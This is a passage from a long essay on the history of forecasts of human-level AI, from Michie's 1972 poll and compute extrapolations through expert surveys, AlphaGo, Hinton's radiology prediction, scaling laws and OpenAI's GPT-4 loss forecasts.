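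Katja Grace, who later led the large surveys of AI researchers, puts the median answer at fifty years, or 2022, in *Michie and overoptimism* (2015). She points out that respondents seem to have had only five answers to choose from, so someone who thought 35 years might have ticked 50. In 2015 she wrote that almost three quarters of the respondents had not yet been proved wrong. Now that 2022 has passed, only the 42% who chose more than 50 years could clearly still be right. Even so, the median forecast was far closer than Simon's or Minsky's.

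The comparison slightly favours the respondents, because by 1972 they had seen fifteen years of slow progress that Simon could not have known about in 1957. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* also notes that Michie's paper gives few details of how the poll worked, and that he may not have run it himself. Michie gave no date of his own for human-level AI and wrote that an objective basis for such forecasts was "lacking at present".

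Official opinion in Britain was turning against AI at about the same time. The head of the Science Research Council, the main funder of British university research, had asked the hydrodynamicist James Lighthill to review the field, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (1973), a review of his survey from McCarthy's files. The council published the survey, with comments by Michie and others, in *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill judged that AI had not delivered what its researchers had promised, and the government later ended support for AI research at all but two universities. He mainly assessed past work, so his survey does not belong in a table of dated forecasts, but it gave researchers a strong reason to be careful about making more of them.

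Few researchers forecast human-level AI over the next two decades. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow job. One of them configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and saved it an estimated $40 million a year. The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined includes only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. The roboticist Hans Moravec made two of them and the AI researcher David Waltz made the third, all by extrapolating computing power.

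### Moravec, Kurzweil and the power of the brain

The method has three steps. The forecaster estimates how many operations a second the brain performs, measures how fast computers are improving, and works out when a computer at a given price will match the brain. If the brain performs B operations a second, an affordable computer performs C in year t₀, and that figure doubles every d years, then

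date = t₀ + d × log₂(B / C)

A computer with a thousandth of the brain's power needs about ten doublings to catch up, which takes 15 years if each doubling takes 18 months.

Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* estimated the brain's computing power at about ten trillion operations a second. He expected a supercomputer to reach that level by 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. Supercomputers passed that speed well before 2010, and the graphics chip in a $500 games console had passed it by 2020, but human-level intelligence did not arrive with the hardware. As a forecast of human-level AI, the 2010 date was at least 16 years too early, while the 2030 date is still open.

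Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, used an estimate 2,000 times higher, at 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. That difference is eleven doublings, which at 18 months each makes the date about 16 years later. *Timeline of AI timelines*, a wiki, lists three dates from an essay Kurzweil wrote in 2001. He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one human brain by about 2023 and of all human brains by about 2049, and he expected the computing power of all human brains to cost one cent by about 2059. Consumer chips in 2023 fell short of the 2023 forecast by a factor of ten or more, even with low-precision arithmetic.

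Ray Kurzweil's best-known forecast, that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029, is still open. Language models can already pass short versions of the test, so the result may depend on how long and rigorous the test is. His forecast of a "singularity" in 2045, when he expects machine intelligence to transform human life beyond recognition, is also open.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, object that many forecasters who go from computing power to AI never try to show that no new ideas are needed. They argue that people can predict progress fairly well when it comes from steady work and money, as it does in computing power, but not when it needs a new idea. Moravec's 2010 date failed on this point. An advantage of the method is that an explicit calculation lets others see which assumption was wrong. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh later examined five famous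 AI predictions, including the Dartmouth proposal and a book by Kurzweil, and concluded that models do better than expert judgement.

### Armstrong and Sotala's count

Armstrong and Sotala tried to look at the whole record of AI predictions, since individual failures are easy to collect. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and found 257 AI predictions made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a usable date for human-level AI.

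Armstrong then reduced each of the 95 forecasts to a single year. If a forecaster gave a range, Armstrong took the midpoint, so "between 2030 and 2050" became 2040. If a forecaster gave a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. For a group of experts, he used the median expert's answer. If someone gave a date only for a weaker system or a superintelligent one, Armstrong used that date unadjusted. For vague phrases such as "during this century", he had to judge whether the speaker meant a range or a deadline. Armstrong notes in *AI timeline prediction data* that the list includes his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, which he counted as a non-expert's and no longer stands by.

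He and Sotala then separated the 62 forecasts by people with relevant expertise from the 33 by journalists, writers and other non-experts, and calculated how far ahead each forecast looked. Experts placed AI 16 to 25 years ahead in 21 of their forecasts (34%), and non-experts did so in 13 of theirs (39%). The experts also disagreed with one another, often by fifty years or more. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise made no visible difference to these forecasts.

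They also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save their own lives, and found little support for it. Of the 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 predicted AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

The cluster is real, but about two thirds of the experts gave dates outside it. The similar spread of expert and non-expert dates does not prove that the two groups are equally accurate, because most of the dates had not yet passed. Armstrong and Sotala found it damning that 15 forecasts already known to have failed looked much like the rest, but only the shorter-range forecasts had had time to fail by 2012.

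### Do the dates always recede?

A common joke is that human-level AI is always twenty years away. The research project AI Impacts checked this with an edited version of the same data, described in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. It removed survey results, duplicates, repeat forecasts by one person within ten years, and entries that were not about general AI or had been collected in a biased way. With a few additions, the edited dataset had 65 forecasts.

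If the joke were true, the number of years people forecast ahead would not depend on when they made the forecast, and the correlation between the two would be close to zero. AI Impacts found a correlation of 0.13, which seems to fit, but most of the forecasts come from a single period of about twenty years, so they are weak evidence about the long run.

The oldest forecasts fit the joke less well. All six from before 1980 had horizons of less than 30 years, the median for the whole set. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance that all six would is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. The founders who spoke in public therefore seem to have been more optimistic than later forecasters. But the median in Michie's poll was fifty years, longer than the thirty to forty years typical of the later surveys that Grace had seen by 2015. The poll also had 63 respondents on this question, far more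 than the dozen or so public forecasts from before 1980.

Forecast dates therefore depend heavily on who makes them. Since 2000, the median date from researchers working specifically on AGI has been 2033, compared with 2051 for other AI researchers, though both groups are small. AI Impacts also estimates that public statements give dates about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, probably because people with exciting views are keener to publish them. Muehlhauser warns that about 70% of the collected forecasts come from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of 1990s futurists, and people one man interviewed in 2011 and 2012, including Shane Legg. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from company leaders, who work on AGI and choose to speak about it.

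Good did move his predicted dates later, but the data contain few series of forecasts by a single person. By contrast, Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all shifted towards earlier dates in recent years.

### Why the founders were so far off

Early programs worked on problems small enough to search. Wolfram Science's *Automated theorem proving* explains that the Logic Theorist tried chains of axioms until it found a proof, and that it managed a few simple theorems before the searches became far too slow. Chess has the same difficulty. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking two moves ahead for each side involves 30⁴, or 810,000, sequences, and looking four moves ahead for each side involves about 656 billion. Michie called this "combinatorial explosion" the natural enemy of the AI researcher. A program that handles a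 small problem may be far from able to handle a slightly larger one, so the early successes were a poor guide to the speed of later progress.

Michie's example of how to avoid exhaustive search is the problem of whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard when two opposite corners are removed. Trying every arrangement is hopeless on a large board. But each domino covers one black square and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour, so the dominoes can't cover the board. A person who notices this doesn't need to search, but nobody knew how to write a program that could find such shortcuts on its own. The National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1997) records that Newell spent much of his later career trying to overcome the inflexibility that kept his early programs from becoming general.

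The founders also misjudged which tasks were hard. Many believed that a machine able to play great chess would have captured the core of human thought. Michie, who had worked on robots, thought that people underrate ordinary skills, such as finding their way around a room, because everyone has practised them since childhood. Deep Blue later showed that a machine could beat Kasparov at chess and be unable to do anything else. Even if Simon had been right about chess in 1967, his forecast that machines would do "any work that a man can do" could still have been decades out.

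Simon and Newell had only a few years of results from unrelated programs, with no common scale on which to measure them, so they could not plot a trend and check it the following year. Because their forecasts covered ten years, they could also learn little from their mistakes in time to improve. Moravec and Kurzweil had a measured trend, but only in hardware. Today's forecasters also have scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to the computing power and data used to train it, and Sarma and colleagues consider these regular enough to be informative. Forecasters still have to judge what level of measured performance would amount to AGI.

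## 2009 to 2019: the first surveys, the new labs and the Go result

In about 2001, after reading Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Shane Legg settled on a date for human-level AI. He published his most detailed forecast in December 2009, when he was a researcher at University College London and had no company to promote. The following year he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, which Google bought in 2014. Few company leaders have left a written forecast as old or as precise as Legg's.

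### Legg's forecast

For about ten years Legg had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) he gave a probability distribution instead of a single year. The most likely year was still 2025, but the mean was 2028 because he gave the 2030s enough probability to raise it. He put 90% of the probability between 2018 and 2036.

Legg started with computing power, as Moravec and Kurzweil had. He plotted the speed of the fastest supercomputers over fifty years and expected 10¹⁸ operations a second by 2020 and 10²⁰ before 2030. He concluded that hardware was unlikely to be the obstacle, so the main question was whether anyone would find the right algorithms. Judging from neuroscience, the brain seemed to learn from rewards in much the same way as some existing programs, which suggested that those programs contained part of a workable design. He considered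 the cortex the hard part, but guessed that machine-learning researchers would have models able to do its job within ten years.

Legg described an earlier step in the reasoning to Patel in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, an interview from October 2023. Kurzweil had convinced him that computing power and the world's stock of data would both grow exponentially for decades. An algorithm that could exploit both would become increasingly valuable, so people would probably look for one and find it. During the 2020s they would be able to train it on more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, which he expected to lead eventually to AGI. Moravec had given little reason to expect the missing ideas to turn up. Legg argued that people would have a growing incentive to look for them, but that incentive doesn't indicate how long the search will take.

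Some of his intermediate forecasts have resolved. The fastest supercomputer of 2020, Japan's Fugaku, reached 4.4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second on the test Legg used, a little under half of what he expected. An American machine passed 10¹⁸ in 2022. His figure of 10²⁰ before 2030 looks much too high, since the record in late 2024 was about 1.7 × 10¹⁸. Researchers did have powerful generative models by 2019, but built them with transformers, not the methods Legg had listed.

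At the end of 2011 Legg also predicted that within eight years there would be an "impressive proto-AGI", a single system that learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language and could solve simple problems that were new to it. DeepMind's Gato came close in May 2022. It played Atari games, captioned images, chatted and controlled a robot arm, but it did not handle sound. If Gato is generously counted as a proto-AGI, Legg's date was two and a half years too early, though a team that wanted to build such a system might have managed it by then.

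Legg has kept 2028 as his 50% date for AGI. In a 2011 interview he gave a 10% chance by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. He repeated the 50% estimate to Patel in 2023 and stood by it in spring 2024, according to ITPro Today's *DeepMind Co-founder* (2024). The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* reports that in December 2025 he applied the estimate to "minimal AGI", an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. He expected full AGI, which would also be capable of exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI.

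He was still "comfortable" with 50% in mid-September 2026, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. Executives at OpenAI and Nvidia had claimed that AGI had arrived, but he called this premature, although in 2009 he had predicted that sceptics would deny AGI's arrival when it came. Inc. Russia reports that by about the end of November he had raised the figure to 65%, after a run of scientific results that researchers obtained with AI.

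Legg's date has therefore barely slipped in fifteen years, though his target may have changed. "Minimal AGI" matches the definition he gave Patel in 2023, but in 2009 he wrote only of "roughly human level" AGI, which could have meant something harder. The late end of his forecast has also changed. In December 2011 he said his prediction was unchanged and described it as a log-normal curve, a bell with a long right-hand tail, with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. That curve has a median of about 2027 and reaches 90% in 2036 or 2037, well before the 2050 he had given his interviewer.

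Keeping the same date for so long also means Legg has become more confident. On his 2011 curve, AGI had about an even chance of arriving by the end of 2026. Someone who still held that curve, and had since learned only that AGI had not arrived, would now give it roughly a one in four chance of arriving by the end of 2028, but Legg gives it 65%. He must have taken the progress of the last fifteen years as strong evidence that AGI is close. That is reasonable, but it means his recent forecasts depend more on that progress than on the 2009 calculation.

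Hassabis now recalls that DeepMind's founders expected AGI to take about twenty years from 2010, and he thinks they are on track. That would put AGI at about 2030, a few years later than the dates Legg wrote down at the time.

### Surveys from 2009 to 2013

Legg's forecast was not far from those of other people who worked on AGI. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel surveyed 21 attendees of AGI-09, the second Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, held in Virginia in March 2009, and reported the results in *How long until human-level AI?* (2011). They asked about four milestones, which Kurzweil Library's *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010) lists as passing a Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science and surpassing human intelligence. The median respondent gave AI a 50% chance of passing the Turing test by 2040.

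The respondents disagreed strongly about the dates and even the order of the milestones, though they agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the others. The survey also asked them to imagine $100 billion of extra funding (a typo made it $1 billion in some copies). This moved their dates by only a few years, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. Apparently they did not think a lack of money was holding the field back. Legg, by contrast, counted on investment, because he expected better algorithms to attract more spending on computers and data.

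Sandberg and Bostrom (2011), in *Machine Intelligence Survey*, put a similar question to people at a conference in Oxford, about half of them from outside AI, and got a median answer of 2050. They also asked whether IBM's Watson would beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, which would be settled within weeks. The median answer was 64.5%. Watson won, which gives that answer a Brier score of about 0.13, better than the 0.25 for an answer of 50%. There were no real differences between the philosophers, the AI researchers and the other academics.

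In the best-known of these early surveys, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom compared four groups: people who had attended a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two AGI conferences in Oxford in December 2012, members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the 100 most cited authors in AI. Müller and Bostrom used the easier definition of HLMI, which covers most human professions rather than all of them, and told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

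| Group | Respondents | Event | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 conference, 2009 | 21 | Passing a Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Oxford conference, 2011 | 35 | Human-level machine intelligence | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | Most human professions | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences, 2012 | 72 | Most human professions | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
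| Greek AI association | 26 | Most human professions | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| Most cited AI authors | 29 | Most human professions | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |

All the medians for a 50% chance fall between 2040 and 2050, a decade or two after Legg's. Attendees of the AGI conferences gave a median date ten years earlier than the most cited authors did. But only 29 of the 100 most cited authors replied, compared with 65% of the AGI conference attendees, and in every group, people with something to say about AGI may have been more likely to answer.

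Most of the 10% dates have now passed without human-level machines arriving, but this is only weak evidence against the forecasts, because even sound ones would usually have that result. If short Turing tests count, language models have already passed the test, ahead of the AGI-09 median of 2040. Nick Bostrom himself thought the answers were too confident about the far future. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he wrote that a 10% chance of no HLMI by 2075, or even by 2100, seemed too low.

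### The 2016 survey

Each of these surveys reached a few dozen people at most in any one group. In 2016 Grace and her colleagues wrote to everyone who had published at the two main machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 people (21%) replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2018) reports a median year of 2061 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), under the stricter definition that covers every task, and a 10% chance of it by 2025.

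Respondents from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those from North America expected it in 74. Seniority and citation count made no clear difference, though one would expect the most cited respondents to give earlier or later dates than the rest if leading researchers had better information about when HLMI will arrive.

The survey also asked about the full automation of labour. The median answer was 2138, 77 years later than for HLMI, even though occupations consist of tasks and HLMI would by definition be able to do every task.

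The earlier questions may explain part of the gap. Respondents who got the HLMI version were given a general definition straight away. Those who got the other version first considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate probably leads people to name a later year. The survey assigned respondents to the two versions at random, so the difference is unlikely to come from one group having been more optimistic to begin with.

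There were also smaller inconsistencies. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander points to one in the answers about image recognition. Respondents asked when there would be a 50% chance of success said 2020, while those asked for the chance of success by 2026 said 50%. He suggests that many of them had never thought about such questions and produced a number on the spot.

Changing the wording therefore moved the median by far more than the ten-year gap between respondents at the AGI conferences and the most cited authors. The 2061 figure is weak evidence that AGI is far off, and the respondents would probably have readily abandoned it if asked to explain it.

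The respondents did better on narrower questions, at least at first. The survey covered 32 milestones, and when Alexander graded the forecasts in 2023, he found the median too early for six and too late for six. Respondents had expected AI to be able to write a high-school history essay in 2023, which was exactly right by his grading. They had also expected a program to beat the best human players at Angry Birds by 2020, and none had.

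Results since 2023 suggest that some of the most distant dates were too late. Respondents had expected AI to match the top competitors in the Putnam, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, in 2051. DeepSeek reported in November 2025 that one of its models had scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's exam, well above the best human score. For proving theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, the median was 2066. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with the company's model Claude. It passed a series of independent technical checks within a week, according to Inc. Russia, though the institute that offers a prize for the problem has not yet accepted it. Because a person took part, the proof may not strictly meet the milestone, but 2066 now looks decades too late.

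### Who chooses to work on AGI

In a comment on Legg's 2009 post, the researcher Carl Shulman asked how Legg could be 90% sure of an 18-year window when equally clever and knowledgeable people disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed neuroscience and computing trends and thought about AGI had roughly similar estimates. He added that this was quite likely a selection effect, both in whom he asked and in who bothered to study all these subjects. Shulman then named Josh Tenenbaum, an expert on both AI and the mind, who disagreed very strongly with the estimates. Legg answered that cognitive science was unlikely to help much with AGI.

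The selection argument is that people who expect AGI soon are the ones who choose to work on it. This effect could be large. Suppose 1,000 AI researchers all have the same information, and their guesses are spread evenly from 10 to 90 years away, with a median of 50. If only those who expect AGI within 30 years go to work on it, that group will have 250 people and a median of 20 years, while the other 750 will have a median of 60. Selection alone would then produce a 40-year gap between the people building AGI and the other researchers.

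The real gap is smaller for the typical researcher. In statements made since 2000, AI Impacts found a difference of 18 years between the two groups' medians. The most optimistic AGI researchers predict AGI only about five years earlier than the most optimistic of the others, while the gap among the least optimistic is sixty years or more. Selection would produce roughly this pattern, since both groups include optimists but few pessimists make a career of AGI.

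The AGI researchers could be right despite this selection, since someone who notices real evidence that AGI is near may both predict an earlier date and change jobs. Selection also affects the mainstream group. Legg wrote in 2009 that most of the AGI researchers he knew avoided the term in their papers for fear that colleagues would call them cranks. DeepMind's first safety researcher, hired in about 2013, agreed to work only part-time because he worried about his career. If predicting an early date damaged a person's reputation, some mainstream researchers will have kept their early dates to themselves, and a promise of anonymity in surveys would only partly correct for that.

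Company leaders' forecasts can be early because the leaders want to please investors, or because people who expect AI soon are more likely to start AI companies. Legg's case helps to separate these explanations. He had his date about nine years before DeepMind existed, so fundraising cannot have caused it, but his forecast may well have been the reason he started the company.

OpenAI's founders were more guarded. They gave no date in their December 2015 announcement, and wrote that AI's surprising history made it hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach.

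### Go

Go was harder for computers than chess for two reasons. A player has about 250 legal moves in a typical Go position, compared with about 30 in chess, so looking two moves ahead for each side involves about 3.9 billion sequences in Go and 810,000 in chess. Programmers also had no good way to write rules for judging who was winning. From 2006 the best programs estimated who was ahead by playing out thousands of partly random games from each position and counting the wins, a method called Monte Carlo tree search.

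Rémi Coulom, who had invented that method and written the program Crazy Stone, was as well placed as anyone to judge how much progress was still needed. In March 2014 Crazy Stone beat a leading professional, but only with a four-stone head start. Levinovitz (2014), in *The Mystery of Go, the Ancient Game That Computers Still Can't Win*, asked Coulom when a program would win without a head start. Coulom said maybe ten years, but that he did not like making predictions.

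Seven months later, in December 2014, researchers at DeepMind, Google and the University of Toronto published a paper on a neural network that had learned from human games to predict an expert's next move. It was right 55% of the time and, without looking ahead, played about as well as a strong Monte Carlo program. The paper gave readers good reason to doubt that Go would take until 2024.

DeepMind combined the two approaches in AlphaGo. One network proposed promising moves, so the program did not have to search all 250. Another, which learned from games AlphaGo had played against itself, estimated who was winning. In October 2015 AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in a private match, and DeepMind kept the result secret until late January 2016. For more than three months its staff knew that the problem was largely solved, while almost everyone else thought a solution was years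 away. In March AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Lee had studied the games against Fan and expected to win 5–0 or 4–1, but he lost 4–1.

Coulom's guess was eight years too late. He led the field at the time, but his method had nearly reached its limit on its own, and the advance came from people who combined it with a different one. DeepMind's leaders had better information than outsiders because they had a working program, but this put them only months ahead, and only on a single game.

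The miss may also look bigger than it was. Press reports that Go had been a decade away relied heavily on Coulom's remark. Miles Brundage argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that the result was closer to the existing trend than it seemed, given the unusual amount of hardware and effort DeepMind had put in.

Respondents to the 2016 survey estimated when a Go program would beat the best players after training on only as many games as those players had played, about 50,000. People sometimes wrongly cite their answers as proof that experts still thought Go was years away after AlphaGo had won. The question included the comparison that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself. AlphaGo Zero, a stronger successor from 2017, still needed 4.9 million. The median answer was the middle of 2024, which was too optimistic, and respondents to the 2022 survey moved it to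 2032.

### Hinton on radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton made the opposite mistake to Coulom's by predicting a breakthrough too early. At a conference in Toronto in November 2016, he said that people should stop training radiologists because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than them within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

Both deadlines have passed. Hinton was right about some narrow tasks. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney et al., 2020) found that Google's system read mammograms more accurately than six radiologists in a controlled comparison. But the profession grew, and American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology places in 2025 (Mousa, 2025, *The algorithm will see you now*). If hospitals had taken Hinton's advice, they would have made an existing shortage worse.

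Mousa cites a study in which radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images and the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. Hospitals also have to deal with regulators and insurers before a program can work alone, and doctors tend to order more scans when scans become quicker to read. Hinton knew as much as anyone about how well neural networks would recognise images, but his forecast about radiologists also depended on how hospitals work. He told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

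The Go forecast had no such complication, because winning the game was the whole of the job.

### Yudkowsky's argument about unforeseen breakthroughs

In 2017 MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* that a breakthrough often still seems decades away a few years before it happens, even to the scientists who are about to make it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in December 1903. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi thought a uranium chain reaction was about 90% likely to be impossible, and he ran the first one in December 1942.

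Yudkowsky thinks this happens because researchers judge how far off a breakthrough is by how hard the problem feels with the tools they have. Until someone finds the last missing idea, the work goes just as badly two years before success as it does twenty years before. Outsiders know even less. So when eminent researchers say that AGI is far off, they may only be reporting that they don't yet know how to build it.

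He offered a small test of this. At a conference he had asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one of them chose high scores on Winograd schemas, sentences in which working out what a pronoun refers to takes common sense. Within months a program made an unexpectedly large gain on them, though its score was still below 80%. The panellist was right, but programs passed 80% in 2019, soon after the two years ended.

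The title comes from a 1968 psychology experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where people were filling in forms. Three quarters of those alone reported it, but only a tenth of those sitting with two actors who ignored it did. A fire alarm lets people leave without looking foolish. Yudkowsky thought there would be no such signal for AGI, so anyone waiting for respected people to agree that it was close would wait too long. He did not claim to know that AGI was near.

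Yudkowsky's examples are hand-picked, which limits what they can show. Suppose leading scientists said that 100 different inventions were decades away, and were right about 95 of them. The other five would still provide plenty of anecdotes about mistaken scientists, even though such forecasts were nearly always correct. To judge how reliable these forecasts are, we would have to count the correct ones too, and he does not. Wright described his own mistaken forecast of fifty years in a 1908 speech, after he had become famous for flying. An inventor who made the same forecast and never succeeded would have had no reason to repeat it.

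Plenty of leaders have made the opposite error. Simon and Minsky thought human-level machines would arrive within a generation, and sixty years later people still dispute whether they have. Even in 1939, not all experts agreed with Fermi. Leo Szilard, who was working on the same problem in the same city, took the possibility of a chain reaction very seriously and had patented the idea five years earlier.

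A weaker version of the argument still holds despite these objections. A few clear cases, including Coulom's more recent forecast, are enough to show that a leading scientist can be badly wrong about something only two or three years away, so a confident forecast of "not for decades" doesn't rule out an early arrival. But AlphaGo's builders did foresee their breakthrough, because they could measure the program's strength as it improved, and Wright and Fermi had no comparable measure of how close they were.

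## 2020 to 2023: language models and who expected them

In January 2020 researchers at OpenAI reported that language models, which are programs that learn to predict text, improved along a smooth curve as the researchers used more computing power to train them. A lab that knew the curve could estimate how well a model would predict text before training it. Over the next three years language models did much better than most forecasters outside the labs had expected.

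### The scaling law

A language model gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Its loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better predictions. A model that always gave the right token a 10% chance would have a loss of 2.3, and one that always gave it a 20% chance would have a loss of 1.6.

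Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from under a thousand parameters to more than a billion on text from web pages. When they chose the best model size for a computing budget C and had enough text, the loss followed

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

with C in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day.

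A budget of 1 gives a loss of 2.66, and a budget of 10 gives 2.37. Every tenfold increase divides the loss by 10^0.05, or about 1.12. The step from 1 to 10 raises the typical chance the model gives to the right token from 7.0% to 9.4%. This is a modest improvement for ten times the computing power, and halving the loss would take about a million (2²⁰) times as much. But the improvement was dependable, and the loss kept following the curve as the computing budget grew by a factor of about a hundred million. Details such as the depth or width of the network made little difference.

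The scaling law relates computing power to the performance of the AI system itself, which the hardware trends used by Moravec and Kurzweil did not. Under this law, part of AI progress depends on spending, which company leaders decide. A lab head who knows the budget for the next model can therefore roughly predict its loss.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local descriptions of experiments, because the slope can change from one range or method to another. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra computing power to train larger models and relatively little to train on more text. But in 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that smaller models trained on much more text did better with the same computing power, and labs fitted new curves and continued to extrapolate.

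Anyone could read the paper, but its authors were unusually well placed to act on the law it described. Four of the ten, including Kaplan and Amodei, were among Anthropic's founders.

### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4

The best evidence that insiders can forecast their own models comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company trained a series of small models by the same method as GPT-4, each with at most a ten-thousandth of its computing power, and fitted the curve

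L(C) = aC^b + c

where b is negative and c is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power removes. It made its forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run. The test text was OpenAI's own computer code, which it had kept out of the training data. GPT-4's final loss landed almost exactly on the curve. In money terms, if cost is proportional to computing power, a factor of 10,000 is the difference between a $10,000 experiment and a $100 million one.

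OpenAI also forecast part of GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, from models trained with at most a thousandth of its computing power. It left out the 15 hardest problems, which small models solve too rarely to provide much basis for extrapolation, and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. The other forecasts were nearly as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

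Some caution is warranted because OpenAI reported its own success, and a company whose forecast had failed might not have published it. The report also omits GPT-4's size, training data and computing power, so outsiders can't repeat the calculation. However, OpenAI says it registered the coding forecasts before training finished, and it reported the miss on the easy problems.

Outsiders could do some of this themselves. *Retrospective on GPT-4 predictions after the release of GPT-4* compares an earlier forecast of the model's loss, 1.87 per word, with a later estimate of about 1.85. The check is indirect because the same forecaster worked out the second number from GPT-4's score on an exam benchmark. Still, it suggests that someone with the published research and a reasonable guess about the budget could get close. OpenAI's advantage was having the small models and knowing the budget.

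### From loss to abilities

A forecaster who knows a model's loss still cannot tell which tasks the model will be able to do. Suppose a mathematics problem takes 20 steps and one wrong step spoils the answer. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve about 1% of such problems. At 90% a step it will solve 12%, at 95% 36%, and at 99% 82%. Someone who looked only at the final answers would see almost no progress for years and then a sudden jump, even if the underlying skill had improved steadily.

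*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) examines a different difficulty, which arises with multiple-choice tests. A model's choice depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. The loss measures only the probability of the correct text, so a forecaster also has to predict the probabilities the model will give to the specific wrong answers listed.

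Some trends reverse. In the Hindsight Neglect task, a model must judge whether a bet was sensible when it was made, even if it turned out badly. Larger models had been getting worse at this, so extrapolating that trend would have predicted a poor result for GPT-4, but it did far better than its predecessors. OpenAI acknowledged that "certain capabilities remain hard to predict". It reported that GPT-4 scored in about the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, where GPT-3.5 had been in the bottom tenth, and that both models were in the bottom 5% at competitive programming. OpenAI does not report having forecast any of these results.

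OpenAI's staff were also surprised by how popular ChatGPT became. The company released it on 30 November 2022 as a research preview, using a model similar to ones already available to developers for months. By some estimates it had 100 million users in January, which would make it the fastest-growing internet service ever, according to MIT Technology Review's *ChatGPT is everywhere. Here's where it came from* (2023). John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who worked on ChatGPT, told the same magazine a few weeks later that he had expected it to gain a following, but not to become this popular. His colleagues described similar surprise. They knew what the model could do but could not predict from that how many people would want a free chat window, much as Hinton could not predict from his knowledge of image recognition what hospitals would do.

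### The MATH forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, paid for forecasts on four benchmarks through Hypermind, a site where people compete for prize money. Sixty to seventy people took part. They predicted the best score any AI system would have reached by 30 June in each of the next four years.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
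|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial version | Classifying pictures that have been altered to fool the system | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the ranges the forecasters had thought 90% likely. Progress on the altered pictures was slower than the forecasters expected, so they were not pessimistic about AI in general.

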